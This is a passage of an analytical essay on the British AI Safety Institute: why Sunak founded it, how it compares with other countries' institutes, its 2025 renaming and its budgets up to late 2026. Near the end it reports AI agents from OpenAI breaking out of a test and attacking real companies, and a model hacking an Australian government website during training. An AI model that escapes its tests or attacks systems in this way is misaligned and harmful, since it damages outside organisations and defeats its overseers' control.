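Hogarth's February report quoted praise from the industry. Demis Hassabis was "excited" by the institute, and Sam Altman thought it was "poised to make important contributions". Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, applauded the decision to give it its own testing capacity. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, hoped that it would bring hard data to a field "rife with wild speculations". LeCun's support matters a little more than the others' because he was sceptical about the extreme risks that had led Sunak to create the institute.

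These comments date from the institute's launch, when it had tested very little, so they endorse the idea of the institute rather than its work. The companies also had an interest in it, because a testing body that could not stop a release gave them expert help and some public credibility at little risk. It suited them better than the licences Labour had proposed in 2023.

The Ada Lovelace Institute reached a harsher verdict in May 2024, after talking to dozens of people who worked on evaluations or on safety in other industries. It complained that the government's institute usually had to question models from outside and could not inspect their training data. It also warned of a "bait-and-switch", in which officials test one version of a model and the company then builds products on another that behaves differently. Its most basic objection was that a model's safety depends on where people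 use it, so testing the model in a laboratory reveals little about an app built on it. It wanted the government's institute to work with each sector's regulators, and it wanted Parliament to give that institute the power to obtain models and training data and to block dangerous releases.

The Ada Lovelace Institute had its own interest in criticising the AI Safety Institute, because each of the new body's difficulties helped the case for legislation. It had also argued before Bletchley for a much broader idea of AI safety. But its criticisms were specific, and the AI Safety Institute's own staff conceded in May that people might use models in ways the tests had not anticipated. Nor was the Ada Lovelace Institute simply hostile, since according to CEPA it has since called the AI Safety Institute's work "world-leading".

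Its comparison with medicines is less convincing. A drugs regulator can refuse a product because clinical trials give it fairly reliable evidence. Irving himself said the science of evaluation was not strong enough to rule out every risk, so officials with the power to block a model in 2024 would often have had to guess. A legal right to see models before release would have been useful even with crude tests, and the institute would not have had to stay on good terms with the companies it was examining. Sunak left office without giving the institute that right. Labour campaigned in the July election on a promise of binding rules for the most powerful developers.

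## Would structural advantages have produced the institute without Sunak?

By the time Sunak left office, Britain could test frontier models better than any other government. A sceptic might argue that it would have developed this ability under almost any Prime Minister. London had a leading AI laboratory, and the country had strong universities and experienced intelligence agencies. A British government can commit money without bargaining for it in a separately elected legislature. Britain had left the European Union, so it did not have to fit its plans into the EU's AI law, and its market was too small for it to regulate American companies alone. On this view, Britain would eventually have decided that testing was the most useful thing it could do about AI, and it did so in 2023 because the models had become alarming enough to test.

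The argument from structural advantages explains things that Sunak's enthusiasm cannot, such as where the institute found its staff and why it relied on the companies' goodwill. It is much weaker if Britain had the same advantages for years without building such a body, or if other countries had them too.

### Six advantages, and who else had them

DeepMind's presence in London helped the institute. The company was founded there in 2010 and sold to Google in 2014, according to Ritchie and colleagues. The institute hired some of its best-known researchers from DeepMind, and CEPA credits recruits from DeepMind and other leading laboratories with helping to build trust with the companies. Google's Gemini Ultra was also among the first models the institute tested before release. But DeepMind had been in London for 13 years before anybody in government could test a frontier model, and the United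 States had several companies of the same rank. DeepMind's presence also gave Britain little control. TIME points out that the company remains part of an American group, and the AI Now Institute describes it as a symbol both of British prowess and of the country's failure to compete at the frontier "without US patronage".

Academics at British universities had worried about advanced AI for longer than most. In 2014 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book about the dangers of machines that surpass people, and the Cambridge physicist Stephen Hawking warned that full artificial intelligence could end the human race. A year later the government paid for a group of universities to set up the Alan Turing Institute, a national centre for data science and AI. Oxford and Cambridge academics were among the Taskforce's first researchers. So Britain had the concern,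 the expertise and a national AI institute for eight years before it had a testing body. Other countries had academic strength too. Geoffrey Hinton, who is British, made his 2012 breakthrough in image recognition with his students at the University of Toronto.

The security agencies are older still. Britain built some of the world's first programmable electronic computers to break German ciphers in the Second World War, and GCHQ continues that work today. Herbie Bradley, who helped to set up the British institute, told CEPA that its partnership with the American government was "very robust", and he attributed this to the Five Eyes, an intelligence-sharing alliance of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The other four members had the same advantage, and America's agencies were far larger. But Britain used its advantage sooner. GCHQ's director joined the Taskforce's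 advisory board in September 2023, whereas President Biden's memorandum directing the American institute to work with the National Security Agency on classified tests came in October 2024.

The Prime Minister's control of public money is less well known abroad. Only the government may propose spending to the House of Commons, according to Fox (2019) in *Power of the Purse*, a guide from the Hansard Society, which studies Parliament. MPs may vote to reduce a department's budget but not to increase it, and Fox knew of no modern case in which they had failed to approve the government's plans by the deadline. Ministers can also move money between headings in a department's budget, within the purposes and limits that Parliament has approved. In 2019 MPs had two days to debate the plans of only four departments before approving £840.7 billion. The Taskforce's £100 million would have been about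 0.012% of that sum, and MPs had no separate vote on it because it was part of DSIT's budget. However, the rule that only the Crown may propose spending dates from 1713, so Prime Ministers who ignored AI had the same power.

Brexit was a limited advantage. Britain could have tested models as an EU member, since France has an AI evaluation centre and the EU's own AI Office conducts evaluations. Because Britain had left, its ministers were not negotiating the EU's AI Act in 2023 and needed their own policy. But between the 2016 referendum and the spring of 2023, successive governments mostly used Brexit to promise lighter regulation than the EU's.

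Britain's weakness beside the United States and the EU helps to explain the form the institute took, but not why Britain was the one to build it. TIME notes that the companies could expand or withdraw an industry worth £5.8 billion to Britain in 2023, which gave ministers a reason not to antagonise them. A government in that position is likely to prefer voluntary testing to licences. But nearly every country outside the United States, China and the EU was weaker still, and Britain remained weak after it built the institute. In July 2026 the Carnegie Endowment (2026) still considered it unclear whether, and on what terms, Britain would have access to the most advanced AI.

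Britain had all six advantages from January 2020, when it left the EU, but neither Boris Johnson nor Liz Truss, who was Prime Minister for seven weeks in 2022, created a testing body. This counts against the argument that the combination is what mattered, since no other country had all six. The best defence of the structural account is that there was little to test before ChatGPT and GPT-4. That is fair, but it changes the claim to one that Britain's advantages and the alarm of 2023 were together enough, whoever was Prime Minister. Other countries' responses can help test this, because the alarm reached every government at about the same time.

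### Seven responses to the same alarm

Araujo and colleagues surveyed the seven jurisdictions that had a testing body or something like one by autumn 2024. Most of the entries below come from their survey, and the information on leaders' roles comes partly from the governments' announcements.

| Jurisdiction | Founding | Stated budget | Staff | Testing role | Leader's involvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
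| Britain | Taskforce in April 2023, institute in November 2023 | £100 million | Dozens of researchers | Evaluations and research | Sunak sought model access from company heads and announced the institute himself |
| United States | November 2023 | $10 million for 2024/25 | About a dozen | Evaluations and standards | Biden signed an order on AI; Vice President Harris announced the institute |
| Japan | February 2024 | Unclear | Not stated | Evaluations and standards | The government led the G7's talks on AI in 2023 |
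| European Union | Early 2024 | €46.5 million to set up | Not stated | Evaluations, alongside regulation | The office followed from the AI Act |
| Singapore | Existing centre, redesignated in May 2024 | $37 million to set up, in 2022 | Not stated | Research | None on record |
| Canada | Funding announced in April 2024 | C$50 million | Not stated | Evaluations | The Deputy Prime Minister announced the funding |
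| France | By autumn 2024 | Unclear | Not stated | Evaluations, research and innovation | President Macron hosted a later summit and promoted investment |

The budgets are not directly comparable. The EU's money was for an office that also regulates a whole market. Singapore gave its centre $37 million in 2022, before the centre took on the role of an AI safety institute. Britain's annual figure is also uncertain. Araujo and colleagues describe the £100 million as lasting until 2030, which would be roughly £15 million a year, or about twice the American budget. That is probably wrong, because the government set no such period and Mint put the institute's annual budget at about £66 million in 2026.

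The timing supports alarm as an explanation. Seven jurisdictions with different constitutions and industries acted within about a year, so it would be odd to credit Sunak with all of it. Some were following Britain, but the EU had been designing its own arrangements since 2021, and American officials had told the British of their plans months before Bletchley. Britain stood out by starting early, with money in April 2023 and a team of researchers by September, when most of the others had neither.

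Canada is the closest match to Britain. It is outside the EU, belongs to the Five Eyes, has excellent AI researchers and could not regulate American companies alone, and its government controls spending in much the same way. Its main disadvantage was having no laboratory of DeepMind's standing. If Britain's advantages and the general alarm had been enough, Canada should have moved about as fast. Instead it announced its funding a year after Britain did, and by the autumn of 2024 Araujo and colleagues could find no public news of the new body's progress. The lack of a DeepMind may explain the difference, but it is at least as likely that Canada was slower because it had no Prime Minister who had made the subject a personal priority.

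France differs because President Macron was interested in AI. It also had a home-grown frontier company, Mistral AI, and its parliament, like Britain's, has little influence over the budget. But Macron was more interested in innovation and investment than in safety, and the French evaluation centre's remit also included innovation. The EU was building an AI Office at the time, which gave France less reason to build its own body. Even so, the French case suggests that whether a leader's enthusiasm for AI produces a safety institute depends on what the leader is enthusiastic about.

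### The American puzzle

The United States is the hardest case to explain if structural advantages decided the matter. It had most of the companies, more researchers and the largest security agencies in the world, and its President took AI risk seriously enough to require companies to report their most powerful training runs. Yet its institute began with $10 million and about a dozen staff, in offices that TIME described as mouldy. Laurie Locascio (2024), the director of NIST, which houses the institute, told Congress in her testimony, *Examining NIST's Priorities for 2025 and Beyond*, that roof leaks had destroyed microscopes worth millions of dollars and that about 63 per cent of NIST's research buildings fell short of federal standards.

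One explanation is that Biden was a weaker sponsor than Sunak, and another is that American Presidents do not control funding. Comparing what Biden asked for with what Congress gave him can partly separate the two.

The United States announced its institute in November 2023, a month into the financial year, so the institute had to wait for a spending bill that Congress was already negotiating. According to Axios' *Congress stuffs NIST's budget with hundreds of millions in earmarks* (2024), NIST had asked for $1.63 billion that year and received $1.46 billion, down from $1.6 billion the year before. Senators reserved $218 million of NIST's budget for projects of their own choosing, more than 20 times the "up to $10 million" that the institute got. The institute's money came out of a research account that was also shrinking. A Democratic aide in the House told FedScoop, a news site that covers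 federal technology, that NIST might have to cut other research as a result.

In March 2024 Biden asked for much more, proposing $50 million in the following year's budget for the institute and NIST's other duties under his AI order. The Federation of American Scientists (2024) published a letter of support from more than 80 organisations, including OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and the American Civil Liberties Union. But as IAPS's *AI Highlights from the Biden Administration's FY2025 Budget Proposal* explains, Congress need not adopt a President's budget, and it did not adopt this part. According to Public Knowledge (2025), an American advocacy group, Congress kept the previous year's cut to NIST in place, and the institute's limit stayed at $10 million a year.

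This would not have happened in Westminster, where Parliament in practice approves what the government asks to spend. Wehner (2006), in *Assessing the Power of the Purse*, tried to measure the difference across 36 countries, using a 2003 survey of budget officials. He gave each legislature up to ten points on each of six features. Three are formal powers: whether it can amend the budget, what happens if it refuses to pass one, and how freely ministers can change spending afterwards. The other three are the time, committees and research staff it has for using those powers. The US Congress scored more than three times as high as the bottom nine, most of which follow the British model. The survey is old, but Fox described much the same British rules in 2019.

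Wehner also checked his scores against practice and found that legislatures that amend budgets tend to score higher than those that do not. He quotes a Commons committee that described its own power over spending as close to "a constitutional myth". Canadian MPs told an earlier researcher that their scrutiny of the budget was "a total waste of time". The Canadian evidence shows the limits of the constitutional argument, since a government that controls spending can fund a testing body quickly but still has to want one.

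There is also some evidence that the American institute had weaker backing from the start. In a letter published by Senator Young's office, a group of senators asked their colleagues for only $10 million, which is what the institute received. Chuck Schumer, then the Democratic leader of the Senate, said in Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Funding* that he had "fought for" the money, and the announcement called it a "down payment". On this evidence, the institute's allies never asked Congress for a larger sum for the first year.

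The American institute was also a small part of Biden's plans. The same budget proposed over $3 billion for AI development, testing and use across the government. Center for AI Policy's *Statement on President's FY25 Budget Request* (2024) highlighted $37 million for the agency that looks after America's nuclear weapons, alongside the $50 million for NIST. Because Biden spread the work across many departments, while Sunak put most of his political effort into a single team, comparing the two institutes' budgets understates what the American government was spending on AI risk as a whole.

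A modest request is not good evidence of a lukewarm President, though, because a President who expects Congress to refuse has reason to ask for less. Wehner points out that governments in general may write their budgets with the legislature's likely reaction in mind. Congress's refusal of the $50 million is firmer evidence that it limited the funding. That sum was about £39 million for a single year, at the exchange rate TIME used. If Britain meant its £100 million to last two or three years, the American programme would have had similar annual funding with the $50 million. Congress allocated $10 million under Biden and the same amount for 2026 under President Trump, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), as one would expect if Congress sets the level and Presidents have little say.

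Congress therefore probably explains most of the difference in the two institutes' funding, and Biden's scattered attention some of the rest. This supports a structural explanation, but the structure that determined funding was the rules for approving public spending, not the companies, researchers and spies the sceptic began with.

Funding could not give Britain every advantage. In August 2024 the American institute, with about a dozen staff, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to their models before release. TIME wrote that the American institute might be better placed than the British one to take the lead if it ever came to securing access alone, because the companies were American.

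### A brief opening

John Kingdon, an American political scientist, proposed a general explanation of why governments suddenly act on things they have long ignored. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), based largely on interviews with people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington, he described three processes that run more or less independently. People come to see some condition as a problem. Specialists work out proposals, often for years and often without a particular problem in mind. Politics changes through elections, new ministers and shifts in public mood. Occasionally the three come together and a "policy window" opens, usually briefly. Someone then has to connect the problem to a proposal while politicians are willing to listen. Kingdon called such people "policy entrepreneurs".

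British AI policy fits Kingdon's account well in two respects. He expected solutions to exist before the problems they end up solving, and the £100 million Taskforce was funded as a growth policy before Sunak decided that it should work on safety. Kingdon also expected timing to matter more than persistence, and the think tanks that had warned of catastrophe for years found a receptive audience only in 2023. Matt Clifford, who knew the researchers and the companies and worked for the Prime Minister, is a good example of a policy entrepreneur.

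The theory also suggests why a delay could have done harm. A Prime Minister who took up the subject 18 months after Sunak did, shortly before the Paris summit turned from safety to investment, would have found the companies and foreign governments less interested.

Kingdon's framework is less helpful for deciding who mattered, because his three processes can usually be found in any event after it has happened. *AI Governance in the GCC States* (2025) applied the framework to the AI strategies of the Gulf monarchies and found that problems and proposals were aligned in Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Oman. Its finding about Qatar's politics is more telling. Politics was the weak point there, because AI governance needed more resources and a higher political priority. Britain was in a similar position in 2021. The government had described the danger in its national strategy and promised work on it,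 but no senior politician was pushing for results.

Kingdon was also writing about a system in which a proposal needs support in several places at once. In Britain, the political part can depend on one person. Sunak faced little pressure from the public, and Gill thought voters were unlikely even to notice the summit's success. Labour put some pressure on him by calling for licences, but he could have responded with just a speech.

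### Britain without Sunak

Boris Johnson considered standing for the Conservative leadership in October 2022, and his record gives some indication of what another Conservative Prime Minister might have done. His government took long-term risks seriously in its 2021 strategy, but he did nothing further about them. With the Vaccine Taskforce, though, he had backed an outsider quickly and generously once he believed there was an emergency. It is unclear whether he would have seen AI as an emergency in May 2023, when most heads of government read the same warnings and did not.

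The government might well have committed the £100 million anyway, since it began as a growth policy. Without the change of direction in June, the money would probably have gone to computing power and AI for public services, with safety as a smaller part of the programme. The white paper's proposal for a central team to monitor risks could have led to a unit in DSIT with a few specialists. That unit would have found it harder to recruit people from OpenAI, and the heads of three companies would have had less reason to promise it access to their unreleased models.

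Without Sunak, Britain would probably still have created a testing body by 2024 or 2025. The American and European bodies were coming anyway, and British officials would have wanted a counterpart that could talk to them. Labour's promised rules for the most powerful developers would also have required people who could examine a model. The British body would most likely have been later and smaller than the actual institute, and closer to Japan's or Canada's. This is a guess, and the foreign examples behind it are not wholly independent of Sunak. Araujo and colleagues judge that the process leading to Bletchley heavily influenced the Japanese institute, so without him there might have been fewer institutes to copy.

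People close to the events give leadership a good deal of the credit. Bradley attributes the institute's success to early political will, freedom to operate, funding and talent. Ministers controlled the first three and had some influence on the fourth. Bradley helped to build the institute, so he may be inclined to praise the decisions behind it. ACOBA, the committee that advised former ministers on new jobs, had less reason to flatter Sunak. When he wanted to become a senior adviser to Anthropic, it wrote in *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC* that AI had been a significant priority of his premiership and that he was "the driving force" behind the summit. That judgement concerns the summit rather than the institute, but Sunak timed the institute's launch to coincide with the summit.

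The evidence best fits the view that Britain's structural advantages set what a leader could achieve, while the leader decided whether and when to try. Johnson governed the same country but left it without a testing body. Biden wanted one and had the companies in his own country, but he could not get Congress to fund it. Canada's government could have funded one in 2023 but waited until the following spring. If this view is right, it makes no sense to divide the credit between Sunak and Britain's advantages, because neither would have produced much in 2023 without the other.

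The institute would probably have been refused model weights even under a more determined Prime Minister, because the firms were mostly American and Britain had no hold over them. No law required firms to report large training runs, but Sunak had a majority in the Commons and could have introduced one. British courts might have struggled to enforce it against a company in California, but Sunak never tested this.

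## What did the 2025 renaming and later budgets change in Britain?

Sunak, who had created the institute as Prime Minister, lost the general election of July 2024 to Keir Starmer's Labour Party. Within weeks the new government shelved £1.3 billion of computing projects that Sunak's ministers had promised, and in February 2025 it took the word "safety" out of the institute's name. But Labour had campaigned for more power over frontier AI companies than Sunak wanted, and it went on to fund the institute generously.

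### The bill that never came

Labour's manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", a pledge that a Labour writer quoted against ministers in LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025). In the King's Speech of July 2024, which set out its planned laws, the government promised more vaguely to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation". Peter Kyle, the new Technology Secretary, told a Financial Times conference that November that the bill would turn the companies' voluntary testing agreements into legal obligations and make the institute an arm's-length body, which ministers would fund but not run. These changes would have ended the institute's reliance on the companies' goodwill and made it harder for a later minister to close it.

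The government did not publish the bill. According to Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King's Speech*, a commentary from March 2026, there was talk of a draft by the end of 2024, and in late 2025 ministers said a consultation was coming, but neither appeared. The May 2026 King's Speech contained no AI bill, according to Mondaq's *King's Speech 2026* (2026). Ministers instead proposed powers for "sandboxes", which would let businesses try out new products, including AI, under controlled conditions.

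The LabourList writer blamed "competing priorities", but the Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed the bill while they sought to align with the Trump administration. By December more than 100 parliamentarians wanted tighter rules, and the campaign group behind them, Control AI, urged Starmer to resist American pressure, according to City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags*. Jonathan Berry, Viscount Camrose, who had answered for the Taskforce in the Lords as Sunak's AI minister, was among those calling for binding international rules. DSIT replied that existing regulators already covered AI and could keep pace with it, which was the position of Sunak's white paper.

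Voters supported AI regulation and were not the obstacle to it. City AM's *Kendall faces tough test to rescue UK's broken AI policy* reported in September 2025 that nearly four in five people in a YouGov poll wanted an AI regulator, and three-quarters wanted the institute to have statutory powers. But such polls are little evidence of how much people care, and a government can safely ignore a popular measure that few people will vote on.

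Starmer resigned in the summer of 2026, and Andy Burnham succeeded him on 20 July. In September Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* found no progress on a bill under Burnham. The government had also rejected a "kill switch", a power to shut down a model in an emergency. The Labour MP Alex Sobel had introduced a bill to ban superintelligent AI, due for debate on 13 November, but it had no government backing, and backbenchers' bills rarely become law.

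On 12 October the government said it was examining stronger legal protections, as WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) reported. Seven weeks later Burnham warned MPs that AI was close to a dangerous tipping point. In the announcement that followed, 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he committed the government to passing a cyber security law covering essential services, data centres and IT suppliers. He also asked AI developers to be transparent and offered them the institute's help in evaluating their models. Labour had promised to make such cooperation mandatory, but almost two and a half years after its election victory the Prime Minister was still asking for it.

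### The supercomputers

In August 2024 the new government shelved plans to spend £800 million on a very powerful supercomputer at Edinburgh University and £500 million on expanding the AI Research Resource, the public computing network to which Sunak had promised the institute priority access. Ministers said their predecessors had announced the projects without setting aside the money.

Labour revived both in the June 2025 spending review, which set departments' budgets for the following years. The Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, pledged up to £750 million for the Edinburgh machine, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported that she would also fund a twentyfold expansion of the AI Research Resource. By January 2026 the expansion was giving researchers and start-ups free computing power, according to the government's own progress report, *AI Opportunities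 Action Plan*.

The delay probably did little harm to the institute's testing, because companies ran their models on their own machines. It mattered more for research on models the institute would have to run itself. The Bristol supercomputer, which already had funding, went ahead.

The episode is evidence about Labour's priorities. Ministers who needed to save money dropped a Conservative commitment on AI within a month, but they kept the institute. They could have closed it just as quickly, since Sunak had created it without an Act of Parliament.

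### Munich, 14 February 2025

Kyle announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference, three days after the Paris summit ended. He said Britain rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists" and wanted growth from AI, but that businesses would use the technology only if they trusted it (*Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*). Donelan had made the same argument in April 2023.

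In its press release *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the government said the institute would now concentrate on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office, the interior ministry, on subjects including how to stop people using AI to make images of child abuse. The institute would also work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ.

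On the same day, the government announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services. A different team, the Sovereign AI unit, made the agreement as part of its job of promoting AI in Britain. But it meant that a company whose models the institute tested was becoming a partner in the government's plans for growth.

Ministers also said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Yet Kyle said in the press release that its work "won't change", and Ian Hogarth, still its chair, said its focus had been on security from the start. Ten days later Kyle told MPs in a written statement, repeated in the Lords as UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), that the name better reflected the priorities the team had "always focussed on".

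### Did the work stay the same?

Kyle's claim was nearly right about the institute's research but wrong about its remit. The founding paper of November 2023 listed bias among the societal harms the institute would test for. The institute reported some early work on bias in February 2024 but did not include the subject in the test results it published that May. When the government renamed the institute, it dropped the commitment to test for bias, which the institute had only begun to carry out.

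| Subject | Before February 2025 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | The main subject of the published tests | Still the main subject |
| Fraud and child abuse images | No dedicated team | A team shared with the Home Office |
| Bias | In the founding paper, with some early work | Outside the remit |
| Loss of human control | In the founding paper, with early tests of autonomy | Still in the remit |
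| Choice of models | The most advanced, ranked by how dangerous they might be | Models from any country, "open or closed" |

The institute continued some research on society. In December 2025 it published findings on how chatbots can shift people's political opinions and on people who turn to chatbots for emotional support. These topics don't count as bias, but they aren't closely related to weapons or fraud either.

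The change in the last row of the table, testing models wherever they came from, was larger than ministers made it sound. In a letter to Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that he had "instructed" the institute to take a leading role in this testing. In his Munich speech, he had mentioned DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose models had just surprised the industry. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so anyone can download and test them. The instruction therefore extended the institute's work to the one area where it did not need a company's permission.

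Kyle still shared the fear that had motivated Sunak. He told Onwurah that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them, and cited the scientific report that Yoshua Bengio had led since Bletchley. According to City AM, he also said in Munich that losing control of advanced AI would be catastrophic. The remit still included this danger, which Sunak had placed among the "most unlikely but extreme cases", even though the word "security" suggests hackers and terrorists.

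### Critics, ministers and Washington

The Ada Lovelace Institute, which had wanted the government's institute to look more closely at how people use AI in practice, objected to the exclusion of bias. The case for its view is that automated systems already discriminate against people, whereas an AI-assisted biological attack is still a forecast. By saying its experts will not study bias, the government also hints to companies that they can neglect it.

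Kyle defended the change by saying that the institute's staff were scientists. He said in Munich that they were not deciding what counted as bias, and that "they are not politicians – nor should they be". He told Onwurah that DSIT dealt with bias through its work on checking AI products and through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, a competition that supported work on reducing discrimination. His point about politics is fair, because testers who rule on whether a chatbot's opinions are acceptable will soon have opponents in Parliament. But by his own description neither programme tested frontier models for bias before their release, so moving the subject elsewhere in the department left a gap.

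Critics could also point to the timing. Britain had just sided with the United States at the Paris summit. On the day Kyle renamed the institute, Vice President Vance spoke at the same Munich conference and accused European governments, including Britain's, of suppressing free speech. Intentionally or not, Kyle had already answered that complaint by promising that the institute would not work on free speech.

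Kyle also praised American companies in his written statement for having "led the way in taking security risks seriously", and he presented the institute as a service to Britain's allies. The institute needed those companies' models and a good relationship with its American counterpart, so it had much to lose from a quarrel with the new administration. No published document shows that Washington asked for the new name. Hogarth's emphasis on national security in 2023, and the presence of GCHQ's director on his first advisory board, suggest that Britain could have chosen the name on its own. Ministers most likely chose a description that was already mostly true and also suited the Americans.

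### Was anything cut?

Published figures show that the institute's budget grew after Sunak left office. Its remit became narrower on bias and broader on crime and open models.

In the June 2025 spending review, the government gave the institute £240 million out of £2 billion for the government's plan to expand the use of AI. Neither Civil Service World nor Pinsent Masons gave a period for the £240 million, but Highways Magazine reported that the £2 billion would cover 2026–27 to 2029–30. If the institute's share covers the same four years, it averages £60 million a year.

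| Figure | Where it comes from | Period |
|---|---|---|
| £240 million | Spending review, June 2025 | Probably the four years to 2029–30 |
| About £66 million | Press reports of the annual budget in 2026 | One year |
| £120 million extra | Treasury announcement, 24 October 2026 | None given |

The £66 million a year that Mint reported is close to that average. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) put the American institute's $10 million at about an eighth of the British budget, which implies a similar British figure of about $80 million, or a little over £60 million. The gap between the two figures is weak evidence of a cut, because they may not count the same things. The average also doesn't show how funding rises or falls from year to year.

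Comparing this with Sunak's plans is harder, because his government promised to maintain an annual sum until the end of the decade but never published the figure. Labour's £240 million seems to run to the same date, but nobody outside government can check whether it matches the amount he promised.

*DSIT spending plans put digital government and AI at heart of reform* (Horton, 2026) reports that DSIT's day-to-day budget was due to rise by £242.3 million in 2026–27 and its investment budget by £722.9 million. The institute was one directorate inside the department, so these totals could hide a small cut to its budget as easily as a small increase.

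The new Chancellor, John Healey, included another £120 million for the institute in his Budget on 28 October 2026, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) describes this as "an additional £120 million investment" for testing new systems and developing technical standards. The announcement gives no period for the money, although it specifies that another body, the AI Economics Institute, will receive £23 million "over the next three years". Spread over three years, the £120 million would add £40 million a year, raising the institute's average budget by about two-thirds. Spent in a single year, it would triple the budget.

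Burnham's office later gave a larger figure, saying that the Budget had put "another £500 million" into frontier AI testing, cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, on top of £200 million at the last spending review. Most of that money is for other bodies, and the £200 million does not match the £240 million that the institute alone received in 2025. The Treasury's £120 million is the safest figure for the institute.

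### Two Prime Ministers

Starmer was interested in AI mostly as a source of growth. He adopted the plan that Matt Clifford wrote for the new government on using AI to grow the economy. In *Prime Minister's speech at London Tech Week 2026* (Starmer, 2026), he opened with a closed soap factory in Warrington that was becoming a data centre, then praised British start-ups and his government's action to simplify regulation. His technology secretaries, Kyle and then Liz Kendall, were largely responsible for the institute.

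Even so, the institute got its £240 million under Starmer. The award was a modest part of a plan for growth, and the same spending review offered up to £500 million to the Sovereign AI unit. But Starmer had not made AI safety his cause, and the incidents of 2026 were still a year away, so the institute did not need a sponsor like Sunak to keep going. Labour may have valued the institute for its own sake, or may simply have continued something that worked and that foreign governments admired, but either way ministers had to choose to fund it again.

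Burnham took office with little to say about AI, according to The Straits Times' *Burnham picks Narayan as first British AI minister to attend Cabinet*. He dissolved DSIT, the institute's parent ministry from the start, and merged most of it into the business department. He also gave Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, the right to attend Cabinet. The institute moved to the Cabinet Office, which supports the Prime Minister. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) also announced an adviser on AI to the Prime Minister and a new AI Taskforce, which handles overall strategy and is unrelated to Hogarth's.

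This formally put the institute closer to the Prime Minister than at any time since 2023, but its founders were unhappy. In Raconteur's *Does Burnham's AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?*, Hogarth warned that officials leave when governments reorganise departments at random, and Clifford called the abolition of DSIT "a big mistake". The article also cited an Institute for Government estimate that a new department costs at least £15 million to set up, not counting lost productivity. Hogarth and Clifford had both worked within the old structure and might be expected to defend it, but their worry about staff is reasonable because the institute's researchers can earn far more elsewhere.

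Burnham did not take a close personal interest in AI until late November. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* quotes the Financial Times' judgement that AI had seemed "largely peripheral" to him in July. Then a cyberattack disrupted the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits. Burnham said the attackers had used AI tools. The institute also briefed him on the growing risks. It believed, but was not certain, that AI's abilities could outpace people's ability to control them.

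On 30 November Burnham told MPs that AI could soon improve itself with little or no human involvement. He announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and said Britain would put AI at the top of its agenda when it led the G20 group of large economies in 2027. He offered other countries the institute's expertise. He had already spoken to Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis and planned to speak to Sam Altman. Sunak had met the same three men in May 2023.

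### What brought the 2026 money?

Burnham's conversion came too late to explain the £120 million, which Healey had announced five weeks earlier. A Chancellor does not put that much money into a Budget against the Prime Minister's wishes, so Burnham must at least have agreed. He had also placed the institute in his own department and its minister in Cabinet. But the public evidence suggests that he agreed to the money without pushing for it. If any politician pressed for it, it was more likely Narayan. He had been the minister for AI since September 2025, and Politico's Andrew McDonald suggested that he might be the only person in the government who really understood the subject.

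The security incidents fit the timing better. That summer OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test and attacked real companies, and Anthropic and Meta had reported similar failures with their own models. In September it emerged that an OpenAI model had hacked an Australian government website during training. AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* mentioned the hack in reporting the British package. On 22 October organisations around the world took websites offline because AI models had found serious flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language. As a result, 32 British government services were unavailable for a time, according to LBC's *Tech tycoons must not be allowed to 'let rip' with AI*.

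The PHP flaws cannot have caused the funding, because the Treasury announced it two days later, too soon for officials to have negotiated a package that included a biosecurity laboratory with up to £200 million of credits for using OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. The summer's incidents came early enough to influence it. The choice of projects also suggests that they did, because the Budget included £40 million for a unit to investigate AI agents that go rogue, which few ministers would have thought of funding a year earlier.

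The incidents explain why ministers spent more on AI security better than they explain why so much of the money went to this institute. *Budget Bytes* (2026), by the technology trade body techUK, counts more than £415 million for AI security in the package, and the institute's £120 million is over a quarter of that. Ministers could have kept testing at its existing level and spent the rest on cyber defence.

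By then the institute had a track record to support its case. In April 2026 it tested Claude Mythos and showed that the model could exploit security weaknesses. Kendall said afterwards that many other countries were "extremely interested" in learning from the institute's work, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). Dan Jarvis, the security minister, cited the same tests that month in the UK government's *Security Minister's speech to CYBERUK 2026* (2026). In a submission to the Treasury, techUK had asked for more money for the institute and called it one of Britain's most credible contributions to AI internationally. That praise is partly self-interested, because techUK's members include companies that would rather face a government tester than a regulator.

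The institute's record and the incidents are hard to separate as reasons for its funding, because a test that shows a model can break into computer systems is both good work and alarming news. The 2025 award came before the alarm of 2026, which weakly suggests that the institute had already earned its funding and that the incidents then persuaded ministers to increase it.

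## What did the 2025 cuts and renaming change in the United States?

Joe Biden's administration created the American institute to help carry out an executive order on AI, and Donald Trump revoked that order soon after he returned to the White House in January 2025. The institute's survival is therefore harder to explain than that of the British one, which Starmer's party had broadly approved of before he inherited it.

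### An institute without a law

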